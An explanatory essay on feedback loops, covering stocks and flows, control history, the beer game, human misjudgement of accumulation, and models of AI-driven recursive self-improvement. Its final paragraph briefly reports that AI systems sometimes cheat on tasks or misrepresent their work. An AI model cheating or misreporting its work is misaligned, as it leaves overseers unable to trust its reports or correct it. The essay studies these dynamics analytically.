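# Feedback loops as a mental model: reinforcing and balancing loops

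## What reinforcing and balancing loops are, and where the idea comes from

A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes in which a quantity affects its own later value. Money in a savings account earns interest, which is added to the balance, so the account earns more interest the next year. This is a reinforcing loop, which pushes a change further in the direction it is already going, up or down. A thermostat and its furnace form a balancing loop, which opposes a change and pulls a quantity towards a goal or a limit. The furnace comes on when the room gets too cold and goes off when it is warm enough. Engineers built such devices for about two thousand years before anyone had a general theory of them. Biologists, economists and managers now use the same two terms, as do people who discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI.

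Many readers outside the sciences meet feedback loops as a "mental model", a simplified picture of how something works that they can carry from one field to another. Farnam Street, a website that Shane Parrish founded, collects such models and covers feedback loops in a book chapter first published in 2021 and revised in 2024. The chapter, in *The Great Mental Models, Volume 3* (Parrish, Beaubien and Leizrowice, 2024), describes a feedback loop as a process whose output returns as an input. It uses the thermostat as an example of a balancing loop, and fashion and poverty as examples of reinforcing loops. In fashion, a trend's popularity makes it more popular until it burns out, and in poverty, related misfortunes make one another worse.

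They also discuss kidnapping. Someone who pays a ransom may save a life, but the kidnappers, and anyone else who is tempted, learn that kidnapping pays. As a loop it looks like this:

> ransoms paid → expected profit from kidnapping → number of kidnappings → ransoms paid

Each arrow means that more of the thing on the left leads to more of the thing on the right, so an increase anywhere in the loop leads to a further increase, and a decrease to a further decrease. If people stop paying ransoms, the expected profit falls and so do kidnappings. Parrish and colleagues point out that this is why most courts would not hold a government liable for refusing to pay. They call the loop powerful, but the drawing doesn't show how large the effects are. The arrows would look the same whether one payment led, on average, to a tenth of a further kidnapping or to three.

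### Stocks and flows

Donella Meadows (2009), in *Thinking in Systems*, gives a stricter definition based on stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that has built up, such as the money in an account or the water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which something fills or drains it. A feedback loop exists when changes in a stock affect the flows into or out of that same stock. A plugged bath under a running tap has a stock and a flow but no loop, because the water comes in at the same rate however full the bath is. If someone turns the tap down as the water nears the rim, there is a loop, because the water level now affects the inflow.

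By Meadows's definition, some systems have no feedback loops, although Parrish and colleagues write that all systems have them. Her definition requires anyone who claims to have found a loop to point to the link that runs from the stock back to the flow. This is useful because it means identifying something to count. In the ransom case, the stock might be the number of people ready to kidnap for money, which rises when news of a payment attracts recruits and falls when people are arrested.

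Stocks also explain why loops take time. A stock changes only as fast as its flows can fill or drain it, and information about its level can affect only later flows. So every loop has some delay before a change feeds back on itself, and a long delay can make a balancing loop overshoot its goal.

### Three small calculations

A stock of 100 that grows by 7 per cent a year becomes 107, then 114.5, and after ten years about 197. Meadows estimates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, which gives ten years here. The next doubling also takes ten years but adds twice as much, so the growth looks almost like a straight line at first and later curves upwards. Reinforcing loops can also cause decline. When soil washes off a field, fewer plants grow there, so fewer roots hold the remaining soil and more of it washes away.

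If a room is 10 degrees too cold and its heater closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap each hour, the gap falls from 10 degrees to 7, then 4.9, then 3.4. The room gains 3 degrees in the first hour and only 1.5 in the third, because the correction shrinks with the gap. Simple balancing loops typically slow down like this as they approach their goal.

A balancing loop may never reach its goal. The room nearly does, but only because nothing else is acting on it. If a draught also takes out 1 degree every hour, the room settles about 3.3 degrees short, where 30 per cent of the gap equals 1 degree. Meadows finds a smaller shortfall in her simulated house, where the thermostat is set to 18°C and the temperature levels off slightly below. When she simulates a leakier house on a very cold night, the room cools even with the furnace running at full power.

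The third calculation concerns loop gain, the fraction of a one-off push that returns after one trip round the loop. Imagine a shop that wins 100 customers with a single advertisement. Each group of new customers recommends the shop to friends, and every 100 of them bring in 50 more. Those 50 bring 25, the 25 bring 12 or 13, and so on. With a gain of g, the total for each original customer is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), for g below 1.

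To see why, call the total S, so S = 1 + g + g² + …. Multiplying S by g gives every term except the first, so S − gS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − g). A gain of 0.5 makes the total 2, and the shop ends with 200 customers. A gain of 0.9 makes it 10, and the shop ends with 1,000. The loop is reinforcing in both cases, but its growth still levels off by itself.

At a gain of exactly 1, every round brings another 100 customers without end, and above 1, each round is bigger than the last. The savings account has a gain of 1.07 a year, because each pound deposited is still there a year later with seven pence of interest added.

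The total is very sensitive to the gain when the gain is near 1. A gain of 0.95 gives a total of 20, twice the total for 0.9. Early customer counts do not help much in predicting whether growth will stop. After three rounds of recommendations, a shop with a gain of 0.9 has about 344 customers and a shop with a gain of 1.1 has about 464, but the first will stop growing at 1,000, while nothing in the loop limits the second. To tell them apart, someone has to measure how many customers each round brings in relative to the last and know whether that ratio will hold.

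### When another loop takes over

Often the ratio does not hold, because few stocks have only one loop acting on them. Meadows's standard example is a population, where births form a reinforcing loop and deaths a balancing one. In 2007 the world had about 21 births and 9 deaths a year for every 1,000 people. The population was therefore growing by 1.2 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in a little under 60 years. If deaths rose to 30 per 1,000 and births stayed the same, the same two loops would make the population shrink. Meadows uses the term loop dominance to describe how the loop with the strongest effect on a stock at a given time determines the stock's behaviour.

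Dominance can pass from one loop to another with no intervention from outside. Let a stock A grow at 10 per cent a year when it is small, and let growth weaken as A approaches a limit K, so that the growth rate is 10% × (1 − A/K). K might be the number of people who could ever want a product, or the number of fish a lake can feed. With K at 1,000, the figures are these:

| Size of the stock A | Growth rate per year | Yearly addition |
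|---|---|---|
| 100 (a tenth of K) | 9% | 9 |
| 500 (half of K) | 5% | 25 |
| 900 (nine tenths of K) | 1% | 9 |

Plotted over time, A forms an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Until A reaches half of K, a larger stock means a larger addition the next year, so the reinforcing loop has the greater effect. After that, the additions shrink as the stock grows because the balancing loop now has the greater effect, but A keeps rising until it reaches K.

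Early in S-shaped growth, it is hard to forecast where the curve will level off. At a tenth of the limit, the stock grows by 9 per cent a year. If the limit were ten times higher, it would grow by 9.9 per cent. Noisy data can easily hide this difference of less than one percentage point between a stock that can grow tenfold and one that can grow a hundredfold. A forecaster who knows that a balancing loop lies ahead can predict the shape of the curve but not its height. Meadows was modest on this point. She wrote that system dynamics studies usually explore what would happen if certain driving factors took certain values, and she told readers to ask what drives those factors.

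### From governors to system dynamics

Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* traces feedback devices to the float valves of Greek water clocks in the third century BC. The best-known early machine is the centrifugal governor. James Watt and Matthew Boulton fitted it to their steam engines at the end of the 1780s, after Boulton had seen a similar mechanism controlling the millstones at a London flour mill. As the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards, and their movement reduces the steam supply. Early governors had the same fault as the draughty room, settling at a speed somewhat off the target. Friction could also make them "hunt", swinging above and below the right speed without settling.

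In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell derived the mathematical conditions under which a simple governor is stable. A balancing loop did not always bring a machine into balance, and whether it did depended on the numbers in the machine's equations.

The next big step came from telephone engineering. Long-distance lines passed the signal through many amplifiers in a row, and each one added distortion. On a Hudson River ferry in August 1927, Harold Black of Bell Labs realised that feeding part of an amplifier's output back to its input with the sign reversed, known as negative feedback, would reduce the distortion but also reduce the amplification. His colleague Harry Nyquist published a general test for the stability of such circuits in 1932, and Black (1934) set out the theory in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, with results from working amplifiers.

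In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow applied the idea to living things. Their essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* analysed purposeful behaviour as correction by negative feedback, as when a hand reaching for a glass keeps reducing the remaining distance. Wiener (1948) named the new field in *Cybernetics*, whose subtitle gave its scope as control and communication "in the animal and the machine".

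All of this work concentrated on balancing loops. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) complained that researchers had neglected the loops that amplify a deviation, and gave everyday examples. Water freezes in a small crack in a rock and widens it, so the crack holds more water the next time. A farmer settles at an arbitrary spot on a uniform plain, others join, a tool shop opens, and eventually a city grows there. A historian who looks for a geographical reason for the city's location will find none, because the plain was the same everywhere. Maruyama concluded that similar starting conditions can lead to very different results, which limits what anyone can predict from even a correctly described reinforcing loop.

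In his economic example, the policy advice depends on which loop is assumed. Economists had long argued that raising the incomes of poor people was useless, since they would have more children and sink back to their old standard of living. This balancing loop served as an argument for doing nothing. Gunnar Myrdal instead described a reinforcing loop in underdeveloped regions, where poor health, low income and low productivity aggravated one another. Myrdal's account favours a strong push in the right direction, after which the loop carries the improvement forward. Both accounts are coherent, so choosing between them requires evidence about how incomes, births and health affect one another, and the answer may differ from place to place.

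Jay Forrester founded the System Dynamics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its members turned such stories into computer models of stocks and flows. Meadows learned the method there and was lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which examined how far population and consumption can grow. She finished a draft of *Thinking in Systems* in 1993 and died in 2001, before it was published.

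### "Negative" does not mean bad

Reinforcing and balancing loops are also called positive and negative feedback, terms that come from engineering. "Positive" and "negative" describe whether the returning effect adds to the original change or subtracts from it, not whether anyone likes the result. But in ordinary speech "negative" means bad, which causes confusion even in writing about feedback.

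Farnam Street's *Mental Model* article on feedback loops correctly begins with the thermostat as an example of a negative loop. The next passage, attributed to Charlie Munger, vice chairman of Berkshire Hathaway, describes the 2008 financial crisis as a "vicious negative-feedback cycle" in which fear led to business contraction and contraction led to greater fear. That loop is reinforcing, because a rise in fear reduces business, which then raises fear further. The two reversals cancel, just as two minus signs multiply to a plus.

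The attribution is wrong as well. The passage comes from *Berkshire's Corporate Performance vs. the S&P 500*, Berkshire Hathaway's letter to shareholders for 2008. Warren Buffett signed it on 27 February 2009, and in it he mentions "Charlie Munger, my partner". Buffett plainly meant "negative" in the everyday sense, and his shareholders will have understood him. But a reader who takes the term in its technical sense would expect the crisis to correct itself, whereas Buffett was arguing that only massive government action could stop it.

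Parrish and colleagues make the same mistake. They explain that reinforcing loops are the positive ones, but later use "negative" to mean harmful when they warn against creating a "negative reinforcing feedback loop". In their own terms, that would be a balancing reinforcing loop.

### How far the popular version holds

The chapter also confuses two senses of the word feedback. Performance reviews, body language and a parent's tone of voice are feedback in the sense of information that someone gives in response to an action. Such feedback becomes part of a loop only if it changes what the other person does next, and if that in turn changes the feedback that follows. One of the chapter's examples does describe a loop, in which people who get visibly upset at criticism train their colleagues to offer only praise, and so miss chances to improve. Much of the advice about giving feedback kindly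 and filtering what one receives may be good, but it does not depend on any loop.

This mixture probably explains why the general definition has loops "helping to refine and improve the system over time". Useful comments do that, but ransoms and poverty, which Parrish and colleagues class as feedback loops, do not. Their later technical definition is better because it requires only that a system's outputs affect its behaviour, not that anything improves.

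Their boldest claim is that any system with an unchecked reinforcing loop is "ultimately unsustainable and destructive". Meadows similarly wrote that such a system will eventually destroy itself, but she added that a balancing loop usually takes effect sooner or later. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, or people take steps to avoid infection. Growth can therefore also end in a plateau, like the top of the S-curve. And a reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.5 settles without a second loop. If whatever keeps the gain below 1 counts as a check, then "unchecked" simply means "runs away", and the claim doesn't help us decide which loops are dangerous.

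The blog article covers this better than the book. It includes an email from Sanjay Bakshi, a visiting professor at MDI, an Indian business school, who objects to seeing every positive loop in business as destructive. Bakshi describes a stock-market bubble as a reinforcing loop inside a larger balancing one. High prices increase optimism, which raises prices further, possibly for a very long time. Eventually shares cost much more than building the companies' assets from scratch, so people build new capacity, and a glut follows. Bakshi does not say when this happens, and it can't be predicted from the two loops alone.

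### Where to push

Meadows also ranked twelve places to intervene to change a system, with the most effective at number one. Delays are ninth, the strength of balancing loops is eighth, and the gain of reinforcing loops is seventh.

Delays would rank higher on Donella Meadows's list of places to intervene in a system if people could change them more often, but a power station takes years to build and a child takes years to grow up. Strengthening a balancing loop can work well, but it has to be strong relative to the force it corrects, and that force may keep growing. Reducing the gain of a reinforcing loop weakens the force and gives the existing balancing loops time to act. Meadows compared this to slowing down a car that is going too fast instead of wishing for more responsive brakes. For the same reason, she preferred progressive income taxes, inheritance taxes and good public schools,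 which weaken the loop by which wealth brings more wealth, to antipoverty programmes, which counteract its results.

She placed ordinary numbers, such as the level of a tax or a minimum wage, at the bottom of the list, except for those that set the gain of a reinforcing loop, such as interest rates and birth rates. She called the list tentative and said every item had exceptions. The arithmetic of loop gain suggests one exception, which is that reducing a gain makes little difference when the gain is already small. Cutting a gain from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the final effect of a push, from 10 times its size to 5 times. Cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 only reduces the effect from 1.25 times to 1.11 times, so the effort might do more good elsewhere.

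## Ordering stock with a delay: how well people reason about loops

A balancing loop can overshoot if its correction arrives late, because some of the correction may still be on the way when the quantity reaches its goal. The next correction may then overshoot in the other direction.

In *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a chapter of *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows simulates a car dealer who wants enough cars on the lot to cover ten days of sales. On day 25, demand rises by 10 per cent and stays there. Without delays, the dealer has no trouble keeping up. Meadows then adds three delays. The dealer averages sales over five days, to avoid reacting to every blip, and makes up only a third of any shortfall with each order. The factory takes five days to deliver. With these delays, the number of cars on the lot falls, recovers, climbs too high and falls again, although demand has changed only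 once.

The dealer tries to reduce the swings by reacting faster. Averaging sales over two days instead of five makes the swings slightly worse, if anything. Making up shortfalls over two days instead of three makes them much worse, while taking six days nearly eliminates them.

### Eleven weeks of orders

A simpler example shows where the swings come from. A shop has 80 items in stock and wants 100. It sells 50 a week and has a standing order for 50, so the stock would stay at 80 if the order didn't change. Each week the manager adds the whole gap between 100 and the current stock to the order. Delivery takes three weeks, and the manager ignores goods already on the way.

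| Week | Stock | Gap | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 120 | −20 | 30 |
| 6 | 140 | −40 | 10 |
| 7 | 140 | −40 | 10 |
| 8 | 120 | −20 | 30 |
| 9 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | 110 |
| 11 | 20 | 80 | 130 |

The manager orders the missing 20 items three times before the first 20 arrive. In week 4 the stock is exactly right, but 40 surplus items are still on their way. The manager then cuts orders for too long, for the same reason. By week 15 the stock reaches 240, so the swings are growing.

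If the manager counts goods on the way, one extra order of 20 is enough. In week 2 the shop still has only 80 items, but 20 extra are coming, so the manager doesn't order any more extra stock. The stock reaches 100 in week 4 and stays there.

A manager who goes on ignoring the goods on the way can still avoid trouble by correcting only a fraction *a* of the gap each week. Let x be the distance between the stock and its target. The delivery that arrives before next week's count comes from the order of two weeks ago, so

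x(next week) = x(this week) − a × x(two weeks ago).

Solving this equation shows that the swings grow if *a* is above about 0.62. Between about 0.15 and 0.62 the stock overshoots but eventually settles, and below 0.15 it rises slowly to 100 without overshooting. If delivery took four weeks, the swings would start to grow at about 0.45. So if a manager corrects half the gap every week, the stock would settle with one supplier, but the swings would keep growing with another who is a week slower. The loop is balancing in both cases, but whether it steadies the stock depends on the fraction corrected and the delay.

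### The beer game

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, tested whether real people would notice the goods on the way. *Management Science* published the study in 1989. He used the beer distribution game, which MIT had developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the customer below them and decide how much to order from the supplier above or, at the factory, how much to brew. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive. Keeping a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing a customer a case costs a dollar. The players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

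The public buys 4 cases a week until week 5, when demand jumps to 8 and stays there. In every game that Sterman analysed, orders and stocks rose and fell in large waves that lasted 21 weeks on average. The waves grew along the chain toward the factory, where orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average. Teams spent ten times as much as Sterman's benchmark, which he found by simulating a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had.

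Sterman had records from 48 games with 192 players, but he kept only 11 games, with 44 players, because the others had bookkeeping errors. The games with the largest swings tended to have the most errors, so the remaining players were probably slightly better than average.

To find out what went wrong, Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions. The rule starts with expected demand and adds a fraction of the gap in stock, after counting some share of the goods already on order toward closing that gap. On average, players counted 34 per cent of those goods, and only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds. One factory player counted none of them and ordered about two thirds of the gap every week. This player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory, which started with 12 cases in stock, later had 69. A factory player on another team counted everything on order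 and corrected about a third of the gap at a time. This player steadied the chain, because the factory's orders varied less than the distributor's.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw the pattern of customer demand. Most drew a wave that peaked at 12 to 40 cases. They blamed the customers for raising their orders and then cutting them just as the beer arrived, and some did not believe the real figures when they saw them. Many thought that better forecasts would have helped, but a manager who orders the same goods three times will end up with too much stock even with a perfect forecast.

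The game is artificial, and hiding information from the players makes it harder. But in an earlier experiment by Sterman, people who made investment decisions alone, with full information and no time limit, also neglected what they had already ordered. It is less clear how far this applies to companies. Sterman did not find it credible that managers forget their own orders. He suggested that the neglect happens across whole markets, though the experiment did not test this. A property developer, for example, knows which of its own offices are under construction but may not know about its competitors'.

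### The same game with AI players

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to AI agents and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Agents using older language models had costs about twice as high as the students'. Those using Qwen-3 4B, a small model that reasons step by step before answering, had costs 77 per cent lower, and up to 80 per cent lower with budget limits and shared information.

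But the agents were unreliable. Over 30 runs with identical demand, Qwen-3's costs averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847 in the worst run. Orders varied more between runs towards the factory end of the chain and as the game went on. Asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, so random noise was not the only cause. Long and colleagues found that the models overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected goods on the way, much as Sterman's players had. Yet telling the agents how much was on the way often made the swings worse. Limiting their budgets worked better and cut costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Further training that rewarded low costs for the whole chain improved reliability most. Stronger models now exist and may not make the same mistakes.

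Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions with language models, including a version of the beer game. The models often reproduced the average effects but not the spread of human answers. This is a serious limitation when models replace human players in a simulated supply chain, because one extreme order can disrupt orders for everyone further up the chain.

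### People in a department store

The beer game is so complicated that failing at it may reveal little about how well people reason about loops. Other experiments therefore used much simpler tasks with no feedback. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave graduate students a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the water level. Fewer than half got it right, according to *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008).

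Cronin and colleagues showed people a graph of how many shoppers enter and leave a department store each minute for half an hour, and asked when the store holds the most people. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and after that more leave than enter. The store is therefore fullest at minute 13, where the two lines cross, and finding this takes no calculation. It is slightly harder to tell when the store is emptiest. That happens at the end, because the store loses more people after minute 13 than it gained before.

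| Participants and task | Found the fullest minute | Found the emptiest minute |
|---|---|---|
| 173 graduate students, original graph | 44% | 31% |
| 63 graduate students, shorter line graph | 52% | 41% |
| 64 graduate students, bar chart | 69% | 55% |
| 78 graduate students, table of numbers | 54% | 45% |
| 59 graduate students, written text | 47% | 42% |
| 47 undergraduates, story about a store, a bathtub or two cars | 28% | 26% |
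| 32 undergraduates who could leave early if correct, first try | 16% | 13% |

The 173 students in the first row were taking a course at MIT, and all had studied calculus. Almost 30 per cent chose the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most. They seem to have thought that a stock peaks when the flow into it does. Cronin and colleagues call this assumption the correlation heuristic.

The wrong answers about the stock don't seem to come simply from trouble reading graphs, since about 95 per cent of the same students could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Replacing the graph with a table or text didn't significantly improve the answers about the stock. The bar chart may have helped a little, though the difference from the line graph could be due to chance. The bathtub and car stories did not clearly help either, but with only 13 to 18 students per story, the experiment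 could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The mistake matters for climate policy. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock, and people were emitting it about twice as fast as natural processes removed it, so the amount would keep rising even if emissions fell by a quarter. Most adults in the experiments that Cronin and colleagues cite expected the amount to rise and fall with emissions.

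People also underestimate the growth that reinforcing loops produce. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people the first few values of a rapidly growing series and asked them to continue it. Often two thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth led to larger errors, so people probably underestimate the fastest-growing loops the most.

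### Whether teaching helps

The evidence is mixed. Sterman (2010) found that an introductory course in system dynamics improved graduate students' understanding of stocks and flows and made them less likely to assume that a stock follows its inflow. This is encouraging, but answering such questions correctly is easier than managing a warehouse.

Shorter interventions have helped less. Wagenaar and Sagaria explained exponential growth to some participants, but their estimates were no better. In the department store experiment with 32 undergraduates, Cronin and colleagues told students which answers were wrong and let them try again for up to an hour. Only 15 per cent of those who had failed to identify the minute when the store was fullest found it on their second try. By the sixth attempt more than 80 per cent of the group had the right answers, but the rest never did. Being told that an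 answer is wrong doesn't explain the mistake, and players in the beer game can blame their results on the customers.

### What the arrows leave out

Many courses and books teach loops with diagrams of words and arrows, which can encourage the same mistake. Richardson (1986) criticised the usual definitions of the arrows in *Problems with causal-loop diagrams*. He returned to the subject in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* when a new notation repeated the problem. The new notation marked an arrow "S" if the two quantities change in the same direction and "O" if they change in opposite directions.

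Richardson's example is an epidemic in which, for simplicity, nobody recovers. An arrow marked "S" runs from the infection rate to the number of sick people. Suppose 100 people are sick, 50 more fall ill this week and 30 the week after. The infection rate has fallen, but the number of sick people has risen to 150 and then to 180. The label is wrong because the infection rate is a flow, which adds to the stock of sick people even when it is falling. Every complete loop contains a stock, so it has at least one arrow with this problem.

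One defence of the labels is that a lower infection rate leaves fewer people sick than there would otherwise have been. Richardson accepted this, but thought that few people would be so careful and that the defence hid the real issue. Plus and minus signs work better because a plus can also mean "adds to" and a minus "subtracts from". The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* later recommended them for this reason, although the magazine had previously used the letters. Richardson's other solution was to draw the stocks and flows explicitly.

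In the shop, that would mean drawing goods on order as a second stock, between the orders and the shelves. A simple loop, in which low stock leads to larger orders and larger orders raise stock, leaves out the goods on order, so it looks the same whether or not the manager counts them. The kidnapping loop has a similar gap. Even if families pay fewer ransoms, the number of people ready to kidnap will keep rising as long as the remaining payments attract more recruits than the police arrest.

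## AI that does AI research

The loop behind recursive self-improvement is short:

> better AI → faster AI research → better AI

The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". As Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the argument relies on each machine building a successor that is better at building the next one.

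Good's argument gives a reason to think the loop is reinforcing, but a reinforcing loop need not explode. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that improvements may become harder to find, or that research may have to wait for something AI can't supply. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any AI help with AI research and others only to full automation. They ask instead whether AI progress could undergo a self-sustaining acceleration, in which it keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. Those inputs include researchers and compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment on AI models.

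### When progress speeds up

Let A be the level of AI and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. A common model of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where k is a constant and r is an elasticity: when A rises by 1 per cent, dA/dt rises by about r per cent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r − 1). In this table A starts at 1 and k is 10 per cent a year:

| r | Growth rate at A = 1 | Growth rate at A = 4 | First doubling | Second doubling | A after 20 years |
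|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 4 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | no finite value |

When r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve approaches a vertical line at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable on that date. The equation would stop fitting before then.

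This threshold differs from the one for loop gain, which determines whether a one-off push dies away. The savings account has a gain above 1, but its balance grows only exponentially, so its r is 1. A research loop can likewise have a gain above 1 without exploding.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, r has been well below 1 with a fixed number of researchers, according to studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Those industries needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. AI could be different because better AI can do some of the extra research itself.

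### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this by following an improvement round the loop. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much training compute to reach the same capability. More efficient training leads to more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which improves efficiency again. For self-sustaining acceleration, the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

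return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1. Capability is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The 6.5 comes from how scores rise with compute, and it means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

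The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must add about 15 per cent to research effort. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, those points double research effort, and the added effort doubles efficiency again.

The available figures fall short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, and the product is

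1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56.

So doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48 per cent. AI would speed up research, but progress would slow if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing.

The inputs are weak. Staff estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The estimate is also for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and covers people's own tasks, whereas research also depends on compute. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, because later models have raised research productivity much more than early ones did.

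The return to research matters just as much. In one estimate the paper cites, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the product about 1.2, which is above the threshold. But research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would lower the return. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

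Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, varied the uncertain inputs of a related model and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of the simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on efficiency would therefore improve the estimate more than better data on any other input. The model leaves out compute for training and experiments, and a shortage of compute for either could make acceleration less likely than in these simulations.

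### How long one round takes

The growth equation assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice someone has to design, train and test the next system first. Ord calls the length of one cycle the "generation time" and shows that whether there can be a vertical asymptote depends on it.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computer chips and take two years to double the chips' speed. On the faster chips, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

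Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. Only finitely many doublings fit into any period, so there is no asymptote. But after about four years, chip speed grows 4,096-fold a year, until some other limit flattens the growth into an S-curve.

Ord thinks a floor of this kind is likely. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but improving only those tools would soon stop helping. Better training methods take months, and new chipmaking technology can take decades. Training runs alone can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

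A floor would not make the loop safe, because AI progress could be dangerously fast even if r is not above 1. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. The world would get ten years of AI progress every year, and safety research and governments might not keep up.

### Evidence for a strong loop

Much of the evidence comes from the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) argues that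 the increase still implies that coding agents more than double researchers' productivity. An uplift of exactly two would give a product of only 0.28 in the calculation above.

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tested its models' judgement. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction and had Claude models suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The results are therefore better evidence that the models are improving than that they have better judgement than researchers.

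Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in people believing these figures. Outsiders can check only some of them. METR's researchers saw internal evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI has published data on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

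A stronger research loop could explain the change, but so could OpenAI catching up on delayed work. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used compute that had become available in the meantime. If so, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a strong loop could keep it going.

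Earlier accelerations also had other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress even if people invented it without help from AI.

### Evidence for a weak loop

AI still fails at some research work. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 can't complete some of the company's research debugging tasks, although experienced researchers can do them in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people have to step in. A model that does well on benchmarks does not always speed up real work.

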